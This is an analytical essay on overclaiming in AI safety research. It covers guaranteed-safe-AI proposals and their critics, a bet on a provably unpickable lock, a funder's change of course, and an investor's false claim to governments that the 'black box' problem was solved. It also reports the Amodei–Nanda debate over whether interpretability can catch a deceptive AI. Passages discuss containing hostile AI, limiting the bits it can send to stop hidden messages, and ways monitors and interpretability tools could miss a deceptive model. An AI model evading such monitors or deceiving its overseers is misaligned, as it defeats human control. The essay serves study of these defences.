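A *sound overapproximation* makes the model more likely to be right by making it less exact. For example, the model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, rather than that it will be 43. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe at every temperature below 50, so it will reject some plans that would have been fine.

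Ammann gives an example from biology. Predicting how often a particular person will cough after catching a new virus is hopeless. But to guarantee that the virus can't infect people at all, she argues, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This is a much smaller job than simulating a human body. However, the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, not every way a piece of DNA could do harm.

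It is hard to keep the ranges narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a checker knows only that x lies between 0 and 1 and has to bound x − x. The answer is always 0, but a simple checker that treats the two x's separately will report a range from −1 to 1. Over a long calculation, errors like this can accumulate until the range includes disaster whatever the AI does. The guarantee is then still correct, but it can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Better methods track how the variables are related, but they require more computation. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that informative bounds of this kind are feasible. Ammann concedes that today's systems with formally verified properties are simpler than the ones she has in mind and take a great deal of labour to build, but she expects AI to do much of that work.

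She also wants a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds liked the monitor but thought it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it seems wrong about the design, since the proof assumes that the model is accurate and the monitor checks whether it is.

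### Three versions of the promise

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the boldest case, some months before GSAI had its name. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher. The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas.

In "Provably Safe Systems", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They write that provably safe infrastructure would stop the plot at every stage. The design software wouldn't produce anything that wasn't provably safe for humans, computer chips wouldn't run uncertified programs, and neither DNA synthesisers nor drones would operate without a proof of safety.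 They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't prove something false, and that a short program that needs little computing power can check a proof that took enormous effort to find.

The later statements promise less:

| | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Ammann's reply, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offers | AGI that can't do what is provably impossible | Quantitative guarantees, including limits on the chance of harm | A way to contain powerful AI that deserves investment but may fail |
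| Is it the only way? | Yes | Necessary, according to the abstract; perhaps not the only route, according to the discussion | No, but a critical part of a portfolio |
| Which AI? | Any, however superintelligent | AI in general, including AI smarter than humans | AI too dangerous to use directly but unable to discover new physics |
| Where? | Software, chips, laboratories, drones and social systems | Eight examples, from translating code to stabilising the climate | Well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots |

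The 2023 paper's title calls provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, while its abstract calls it the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If a guarantee means a proof, the abstract's version is nearly true by definition. This resembles Shackel's ambiguous sentence, which has a startling reading and a trivial one. But Tegmark and Omohundro go beyond the trivial reading by predicting that if no proof of a system's safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit its weaknesses. That prediction is a substantial claim and might be false.

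"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) is bold in some places and cautious in others. It describes GSAI as a family of strategies for solving the technical safety problem "in general", and its abstract promises to argue that the approach is necessary. Later it allows that researchers might get similar guarantees by extracting a readable program from a neural network and proving properties of that program. It also recommends funding cheaper methods, such as testing, at the same time, and expects useful partial successes even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Some of this variation may reflect disagreement among the seventeen authors rather than strategy.

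Ammann, writing for herself and not for her co-authors, denies that GSAI promises "100% safety" or solves the problem of giving an AI good goals. She summarizes it as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", which she admits is a little simplistic. ASL-4 comes from a scale that the AI company Anthropic introduced, and refers roughly to systems at or beyond human level.

### Dickson's objection and the reply

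Ammann found Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argued against the 2023 and 2024 papers together.

His central point is that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could show that certain bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't ruin it.

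He added that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. In his view, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over several years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough either. He accepted that AI would help people find proofs, but doubted that it would help with models and specifications until AI was already too dangerous. Finally, a buyer has no easy way to know whether a machine is the one its safety certificate describes.

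Dickson wrote that most advocates believed they could guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI in the physical world. He thought it would be much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann called this a false dichotomy, because it is also possible to prove an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, a proof could show that the chance of overheating is at most 1% without ruling it out.

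Her answer is correct about the 2024 paper, whose definition includes bounds of this kind. It fits the 2023 paper less well, since that paper described hardware that is provably, physically unable to break its contract, and people making sure that an AGI never lies or escapes. Dickson treated the two papers as one position, and Ammann defended the milder of the two.

The reply also doesn't answer Dickson's central point, because "at most 1%" depends on the model just as much as "never" does. Overapproximation and monitoring do address it, but whether they work for large physical systems is an engineering question that nobody can settle by defining the word "guarantee".

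The promise about DNA synthesis changed under criticism. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring synthesis machines to verify that DNA is safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered in the comments under Ammann's reply that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic way to decide which sequences are safe. He wrote that they had assumed something like a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those.

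A machine like that is far more plausible, but it is a smaller promise than the 2023 paper's design software that produces only what is provably safe for humans. The 2024 paper, which Omohundro also signed, describes a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Omohundro made the narrower claim after signing the broader one. I wouldn't call this a full motte-and-bailey without evidence that he later returned to the broader claim about DNA. He may have had the list in mind all along and written carelessly.

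### "Feasible" in narrow cases, "important" in all of them

The sharpest complaint about GSAI is a short comment under Ammann's reply. Its writer is almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds, since people in the thread call him Zac and he mentions both declining to co-author the draft of the 2024 paper and a bet described below. He wrote that when advocates discuss feasibility, they say GSAI suits well-understood, closed domains and excludes natural language, but when they argue for its importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He added that they present GSAI as an extension of current practice, yet call current practice irresponsible and inadequate. He noted that these claims often come from different advocates, but found them just as frustrating.

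He comes very close to accusing the advocates of a distributed motte-and-bailey, though he doesn't use the term. How well does each part of that charge match what they wrote?

Ammann makes a narrow claim for GSAI. She writes that it is best for domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She thinks it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and unpromising for chatbots. At least three of the eight examples in the 2024 paper fit poorly within those limits: a household robot that must never harm the people it lives with, an AI doctor that recommends treatments, and an agent that designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues did warn that some examples were ambitious, and they explained at length why it is hard to formalise a rule such as "never give harmful advice".

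Dalrymple and colleagues also make the broad claim, though Hatfield-Dodds slightly overstates it. They want developers to demonstrate safety to the standard of aircraft or nuclear plants, but only above some threshold of risk or capability. They expected the kind of modelling GSAI uses to become necessary for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. That covers near-future AI, but not every model on sale when they wrote.

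Both claims also appear in Ammann's reply, so here one person makes both, and she tries to connect them. In her plan, the dangerous AI stays in containment and works on well-defined problems instead of chatting with people. People use only the solutions that pass verification. Each application is narrow, but there could be a great many, including some that protect power grids, software and laboratories from other, uncontained AIs.

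This position is consistent, but it has a large gap. Companies sell general-purpose assistants that talk to people, and verifying a grid controller does not make those assistants safe. One commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work her method could cover, and how anybody would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her post partly addresses hidden messages. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is the only possible one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for problems with a single right answer. Another commenter tried to extend it by assuming that people can safely receive a limited number of bits from a hostile AI, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for that limit.

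The complaint about current practice is the weakest part of the charge, because a method can be useful and still insufficient. Dalrymple and colleagues want more money for testing, but they don't want anyone to rely on testing alone when a failure could be catastrophic. It is fair to say that they consider the alternatives inadequate, though "irresponsible" seems to be Hatfield-Dodds's own word.

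The two groups of advocates overlap. Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann all co-wrote the 2024 paper, which lends credibility to the 2023 one by listing it as a central example of GSAI and referring readers to it for details. Ammann's post argued for something weaker than proof, but Omohundro, commenting under it, thanked her for an excellent response to the critics and then wrote that *any* approach to safety that works against powerful AIs must use formal verification.

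Omohundro had faced much the same complaint the year before. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed fourteen projects that researchers could begin, and Omohundro suggested in the comments that formalising prediction markets and new voting methods would be a good path forward. One reader remarked that this was much less ambitious than controlling superhuman AI. The reader thought this was good for feasibility but no help against AI-designed bioweapons, and so no alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that any low ambition was "just for this initial stage". He openly defended the bold claim and treated the modest projects as steps towards it. That answer is honest, but evidence that the early steps work would not show that the later ones will.

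People who work on GSAI also disagree about it in public. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, one of them described it as a few imperfect layers of protection among many, and concluded that if others agree, "guaranteed" is a misnomer. Someone, apparently Ammann, replied that this didn't match her own idea of GSAI. Another commenter had understood her to mean that GSAI isn't itself a set of imperfect layers, though it could be one part of a wider portfolio that is.

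Outside enthusiasts matter less here than they did for SLT. The host of The Cognitive Revolution opens *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast episode with Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, by hoping for solutions that would let people stop worrying about AI safety altogether. The host calls GSAI a notable attempt to move towards that goal, a milder claim than the subtitle of the 2023 paper.

The charge is about half right. GSAI's advocates have made broad promises and defended narrow ones under the same name, and each kind has lent support to the other. But several advocates have done both, and the most careful of them stated what she was and wasn't claiming.

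### A bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration more than another argument, and he liked Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed project to build a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is small and its parts obey familiar mechanics, but it is a physical object with a clever adversary, so it tests whether proofs can work for more than software. He called the project a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail.

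Omohundro declined, saying that he wasn't into betting and had claimed only that such projects *should* happen. Another co-author of the 2024 paper, apparently Goldhaber, accepted in 2024 and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the verification doesn't show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
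- If the locks do exist, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. A successful attempt gives the win to Hatfield-Dodds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock may study it beforehand.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody seriously tries to pick them, each side gives half its stake to charity.

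At those odds, the challenger only needed to think the chance of success was above about 9%, so taking the bet did not mean they expected the lock to work.

The negotiation showed how hard it is to write a specification. One onlooker asked whether "pick" would include using a custom-built device that does something no locksmith has thought of, or a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that settling such questions is a large part of proving anything about a lock, so the bettors left them to an arbiter. As of early December 2026, the bet is still open, and its first deadline is at the end of the month.

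### Verified code, and a programme that changed course

Software has gone better. Tegmark promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI produces both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported these success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Proving that existing code meets its specification, a year earlier | 68% |
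| The same task in 2025 | 96% |
| Writing code and proof together in Dafny, a language designed for verification | 82% |
| The same in Rust, a general programming language | 44% |
| The same in Lean, a proof assistant | 27% |

These figures are a year old and current models probably do better. Tegmark's group was also verifying the code of the messaging app Signal.

The results support one of GSAI's assumptions, that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Dickson had largely granted this, and his doubts were about the model and the specification. In vericoding, a human still writes the specification, and a messaging app can be verified free of certain bugs without anyone having modelled the people who use it.

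More ambitiously, Tegmark hopes people will stop deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. They would instead use the networks to discover knowledge and then have them export it as verified code. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know, which would make this easier as AI approaches superintelligence. Hatfield-Dodds had raised two objections to plans like this a year earlier. The first was that explicit software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so companies will keep deploying the networks. The second was that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

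The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme that ARIA, a UK government research funder, backs with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, led it until this year. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would persuade the world to deploy such AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

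The programme has since changed direction twice. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop AI with the skills the gatekeeper scheme needed. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of those skills anyway, so ARIA stopped selecting a team and put the money into general verification tools.

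ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that has to pass through it, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without one.

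ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years in charge and stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. She cites an earlier American project in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The programme still plans to address power grids, transport and medical devices later.

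Her list of open challenges includes one of Dickson's objections, that people who receive a proof still need good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. She also writes that the programme's progress depends on how reliable and well aligned AI models turn out to be, and she isn't sure whether to assume they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

This is a long way from the only path to controllable AGI. But ARIA announced each change and gave its reasons, which people don't do when they mean to return quietly to the bold claim later. It cited the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and didn't concede that proofs about physical systems are out of reach. Hatfield-Dodds had already commented on the new focus, better software security, in his exchange under Ammann's reply. He wrote that it would be great and could be part of a safety agenda,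 but wasn't really an AI safety agenda in itself.

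## The claim to governments that AI's "black box" problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group of well-known signatories wrote to President Biden that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem, that nobody can follow the reasoning behind a model's answers. The firm made much the same claim to a US Senate forum and a UK parliamentary committee. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally replied that the claim was false, and two of the signatories later agreed.

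The people who made the boldest promises about GSAI had helped found it, whereas Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, made its claim about other people's interpretability research while arguing against regulation.

### A sentence for the White House, the Senate and the House of Lords

Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, study and modify, thought its definitions were too broad and sent him a letter of protest. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023) described the letter on 3 November, and McNamara said he had signed it. The other signatories included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; the programmer John Carmack; the economist Tyler Cowen; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

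The signatories wrote that advocates of safety rules often bring up the black box problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". They added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. They didn't name any of the advancements.

On 6 December Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the claim in slightly different words to a Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He also complained that people who warn of doom offer little or no data, but he cited no data to show that the black-box problem had been solved.

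Casado's argument depended on that solution. He held that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read the code and find its flaws, so heavy regulation is unnecessary. That is reasonable for ordinary programs, whose code programmers can read. But an AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone can download an open model's numbers, but people can't find the flaws in them without knowing what the numbers mean.

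The third audience was the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and the committee reported in February 2024. The firm's evidence probably arrived late in that period. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts it after the letter to Biden.

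The wording of the British evidence also suggests it was adapted from an American text. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* shares long passages with Casado's Senate statement, with "America" changed to "the U.K.". Andreessen Horowitz left at least one "America" unchanged, telling British peers that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

### What researchers could read inside a network

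In one sense neural networks aren't black boxes. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that researchers know exactly what happens in a network mathematically and just don't know what it means. The signatories were claiming more than access to the mathematics. They described the problem as a lack of transparency about the logic behind a model's conclusions, and they credited recent progress with solving it, although researchers had always been able to look at the numbers.

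The most likely candidate for the recent progress is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can understand. Networks are hard to interpret partly because only a few neurons stand for a single idea, such as one OpenAI researchers found in a very small model that seemed to hold everything the model knew about Canada. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things because a network has more concepts to store than neurons. It stores them as overlapping patterns, an arrangement called superposition.

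Suppose an invented network has two neurons and needs to store three concepts. It could give each one a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across both neurons:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- tax law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts, so watching it alone reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe the first network's activity as a sum of directions like these, using as few as possible at a time. If the activity is (−1, 1.74), one correct description is two parts tax law. Another is three parts tax law, one part bridges and one part French, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so it uses tax law alone. People then work out what each direction, or "feature", stands for by looking at the texts that activate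 it most.

This choice assumes that any given text involves only a few of the network's concepts. That seems plausible, but the numbers alone can't prove it.

In October 2023, about a month before the letter, Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in a one-layer language model. Commercial models were vastly larger and had many layers. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, found results of this kind encouraging but still thought the field's work was "very far from being useful", and said it failed to explain much of models' performance.

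Anthropic applied the method to a large model in May 2024. The new features were often abstract, and many responded to the same idea in several languages or in pictures. But in a section on their inability to evaluate the results, the researchers wrote that it was "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". An autoencoder learns to reproduce a network's activity from few features, and it could do that well without finding the concepts the network really uses.

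A LessWrong commenter found a more specific weakness in a feature that Anthropic had labelled as the idea of an advanced AI escaping control and threatening humanity. The feature was only weakly active on a passage about machines programmed to "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter had picked the example to make a point, but a safety monitor that raised an alarm only when the feature was strongly active would have missed that passage.

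Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote about "The Next Five Hurdles" for the field in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that July. He also warned that most of a network's features might be too rare for anyone to find, and compared them to dark matter. *On AI "Black Boxes"* (Ball, 2024) quotes that warning. Dean Ball's view is useful evidence because he shared some of the firm's politics. He thought regulators were wrong to expect neural networks to be fully explainable. He was impressed that researchers had found tens of millions of features within a few months, but he still wrote that "we are just scratching the surface".

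A year after the letter, correcting a language model's comparison of two decimals still counted as a triumph. Many models at the time wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. By December 2024 Transluce, an independent research lab, had shown that some of the most active parts of one small model were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky writes in If Anyone Builds It that he applauded hard because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Yudkowsky has argued for years that AI is dangerously hard to control, so he isn't a neutral judge, but this example doesn't depend on his forecasts.

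### Objections and concessions

Nanda called the firm's claim "massively against the scientific consensus". He said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it went beyond any reasonable misinterpretation. Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

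Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the sentence "clearly incorrect", but added that he didn't care much about that issue. He signed because he wanted to protect open-source AI, but an official reading the letter would probably have taken his name as support for the technical claim too.

Casado also admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024) reports that he still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page several months later. Neither he nor the firm answered the journalists' request for comment. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that, as far as its authors know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted the US or UK government to correct the record.

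The firm had its own reasons to want officials to believe the claim. In early 2024 Horowitz told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Later that year the firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

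Lovely and his co-author describe how one of the firm's claims about that bill spread. The firm said that a shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, although the bill's sponsor had explained that the rule didn't cover copies outside the original developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a respected AI scientist whose company the firm had invested in, made a similar claim in *Fortune*. The politician Nancy Pelosi then cited Li, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. The two journalists plainly favoured the bill, but readers can check each step in their account.

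### Casper's complaint about headlines

Anthropic's May 2024 paper started an argument about whether researchers shared the blame. On the day it appeared, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, accused the company of overselling its work (Casper 2024, *EIS XIII*). He had published ten predictions about the paper roughly two weeks earlier, and by his count Anthropic achieved three of the ten things on his list.

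He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and −p for each thing it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74, a mild disappointment, since he had expected about 3.74 achievements and the paper had three. He cared more about what the paper lacked, above all evidence that sparse autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods.

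A commenter asked whether Anthropic's steering experiments, which turned a model's features up or down, counted as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited its method instead of listing edits beforehand and then attempting them. He added that Anthropic had not compared the results with those of the many other ways to change a model's behaviour.

He also called some of the paper's sentences motte-and-bailey claims. One was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". It is true if it means that the method finds many features people can understand, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that large models are now interpretable. Such presentation seemed to Casper to have led to a policy memo that dismissed safety advocates on the grounds that interpretability was solved.

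One commenter took this as a reference to the Andreessen Horowitz sentence and called the criticism unfair. The commenter granted that Anthropic's team might have made dubious claims about how much its work helped safety, but said it had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. As evidence, the commenter quoted the paper's remarks about evaluation and Olah telling the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Another commenter said that Andreessen Horowitz was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and that Anthropic's hype hadn't misled it.

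Casper accepted these points as basically fair, and agreed that Olah and his colleagues had been careful to say how much work remained. He still wanted to know where the public's misconception came from, and expected that headline claims contributed. He suggested that researchers might reasonably "write defensively", so that their sentences would be harder for hostile readers to misuse. He admitted that this would be annoying and might not be worth the trouble.

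The dates weaken both sides' evidence. Anthropic published the paper containing the sentence about large models more than six months after the letter to Biden, so that sentence can't have influenced the letter. Olah's interview and the paper's caveats also came too late for anyone drafting the letter in November 2023 to have read them.

Only earlier work could have misled the firm, such as Anthropic's October 2023 result on the one-layer model. Casper's post contains some evidence, mostly favorable to Anthropic, about how the company promoted that result. He complained that the company and its employees always announced groundbreaking progress and then added that more was needed before interpretability was solved, and he linked to the company's October 2023 posts as an example. Anyone who learned about the research from such posts would also have seen the warning. No one in the discussion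 showed that the letter's drafters had read the posts or the research.

Other commenters disagreed about hype in general. One thought that people had systematically overrated this team's work and that the team could do more to prevent it. The commenter considered this especially bad in a field where researchers hope to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Another said that eye-catching results bring people into the field, and a third said that hype attracts useful criticism.

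Defensive writing would probably help a journalist in a hurry. Anthropic could have written that sparse autoencoders find only some interpretable features, and that nobody had yet shown they beat simpler methods at making models safer. But this probably wouldn't have stopped Carmack, who hadn't proofread the letter he signed, or Casado, who left the claim pinned after admitting it was wrong.

### Why the label doesn't fit the firm

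The firm and its co-signatories made a bold statement that critics can quote, while other people (Nanda, Gao and Olah) defended a far more cautious one. This meets the first two conditions for a distributed motte-and-bailey.

The third condition, a shared name, is doubtful. Casado credited the advances to "the AI industry", and a senator might have assumed that he spoke for the people who made them. The signature of LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would have encouraged this assumption. But the signatories wanted to protect open-source AI, not to present an interpretability agenda. They mentioned the research only to answer people who worried about safety, including many interpretability researchers.

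The letter did draw credibility from the research, as the fourth condition requires, but the researchers never offered that credibility and had little to gain from it, because officials who believe a problem is solved have no reason to fund more work on it. Nanda publicly rejected the claim in terms that made it impossible for the firm to cite him in support.

The firm also had no cautious statement to retreat to. When critics challenged Carmack and Casado, they conceded that the sentence was false and didn't claim to have meant only the one-layer model. Lovely and his co-author call the sentence a lie, while Carmack's account of his own part suggests carelessness. Both are simpler explanations than a motte-and-bailey.

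Casper's charge against Anthropic is closer to the original idea because it concerns one organisation's strong headlines and its own weaker claims. But Anthropic put its caveats in the same papers and posts as its headlines, so critics didn't have to press for them.

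## Interpretability in 2025 and 2026: the leaders themselves disagreed

In spring 2025, two leading figures in interpretability published conflicting forecasts within weeks of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to scan even very advanced AI for hidden problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then argued that interpretability wouldn't reliably detect an AI that was trying to deceive people.

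Amodei and Nanda both had direct ties to interpretability research. Amodei's company employs one of the field's best-known teams, and Nanda had once worked there under Chris Olah. So their disagreement doesn't fit the pattern of excited followers and careful leaders.

### A brain scan for AI

Amodei wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models. It would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model into breaking its rules. Developers would scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models. He thought asking a model about its intentions was a poor substitute, like asking people whether they are terrorists.

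Recent results had encouraged him. Anthropic's researchers could now trace some "circuits", groups of features that carry out steps of reasoning. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which led the model to answer "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

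Amodei bet that a reliable scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, but he also announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The 2027 date was a goal rather than a forecast, and he had reason to set it early. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before the dates he bet on for the scan.

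The essay has plenty of hedges. Amodei called the task Herculean and admitted there was still a gap between finding features and making models safer. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found at most 3% of the concepts. He thought it made no sense for governments to mandate scans yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require. But he also wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

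Amodei also asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to limit exports of advanced chips to China, partly to give interpretability another year or two to catch up. Andreessen Horowitz had told officials the black box problem was solved, so they needn't regulate. Amodei told them it was unsolved, but that researchers might solve it in time with some help. His version is far more accurate, though he too used a claim about interpretability to support policies he already favoured.

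Three months earlier, many of the field's researchers had co-written a much more cautious paper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) catalogued what remained unsolved. Its authors included Nanda, Stephen Casper, Max Tegmark and three Anthropic researchers, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu. It appeared in a journal that September and is probably the closest thing the field has to a joint cautious statement. People at Anthropic had therefore presented both the bold and the cautious version of interpretability, although a catalogue of open problems doesn't contradict a bet that somebody will solve them.

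### Why Nanda expected the scan to miss things

In a personal post in May 2025, Nanda answered an argument he had once accepted. According to that argument, a clever enough deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, so its behaviour proves little, but faking its own thoughts seems much harder, so people have to look inside it. Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead, but he thought people who made this argument held behavioural tests to a strict standard that they didn't apply to interpretability.

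He had set out to rebut the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception. On a closer reading, he saw that Amodei hadn't explicitly said this, so he reframed the post, apologised and left a note explaining the mistake.

One of his reasons was that the tools make errors. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, recover a network's overlapping concepts only approximately. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he said that researchers who think they have found a model's pattern for refusing requests have really found that pattern plus some noise. That is accurate enough to predict whether the model will refuse, but ruling out a rare and well-hidden plan would take far more precision.

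Researchers also lack a ground truth to check their answers against. When a model outputs a false statement, it may be lying, mistaken, or following a rule of thumb without any view about the truth. Researchers need to know which of these happened to test a lie detector, but they usually don't know.

Without that check, a wrong explanation can look right for a long time. Nanda's example was a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact with a new one. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda admitted to a similar mistake in one of his own papers. The evidence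 had seemed good, but follow-up work showed that he had got some things wrong.

The absence of deception is harder still to prove. If researchers understand 90% of a model, the deception may be in the other 10%. One commenter under Nanda's post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had ever accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda also worried that something harmful could hide inside the part people thought they understood.

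He called it a very strong statement about future research and said he wasn't that confident in it, partly because huge numbers of AI researchers might one day find methods that nobody can foresee.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Nanda suggested, loosely, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was thinking mainly of superintelligent AI. Anthropic's goal was to detect *most* problems. A scan that caught nine problems in ten would meet that goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. They did disagree about how far the current research could go. Amodei saw a realistic path to dependably diagnosing very advanced AI, while Nanda expected human researchers to fall short with any method, including interpretability. He compared the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

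### One layer among several

Nanda wanted developers to combine many imperfect defences. Some would treat the model as a black box. Developers could read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), question several copies separately and compare their answers, or set up fake opportunities for misbehaviour. Interpretability would add evidence from inside the model.

Using different kinds of methods matters more than using many. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of deceptive plans. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same plan only 0.8% of the time. Together they would catch 99.2%, which is still below the 99.9% that Nanda had in mind. If they all fail on the same plans, the second and third checks add nothing and the developer still misses 20%. Looking inside a model is useful partly because it is likely to fail in different cases from reading the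 model's answers.

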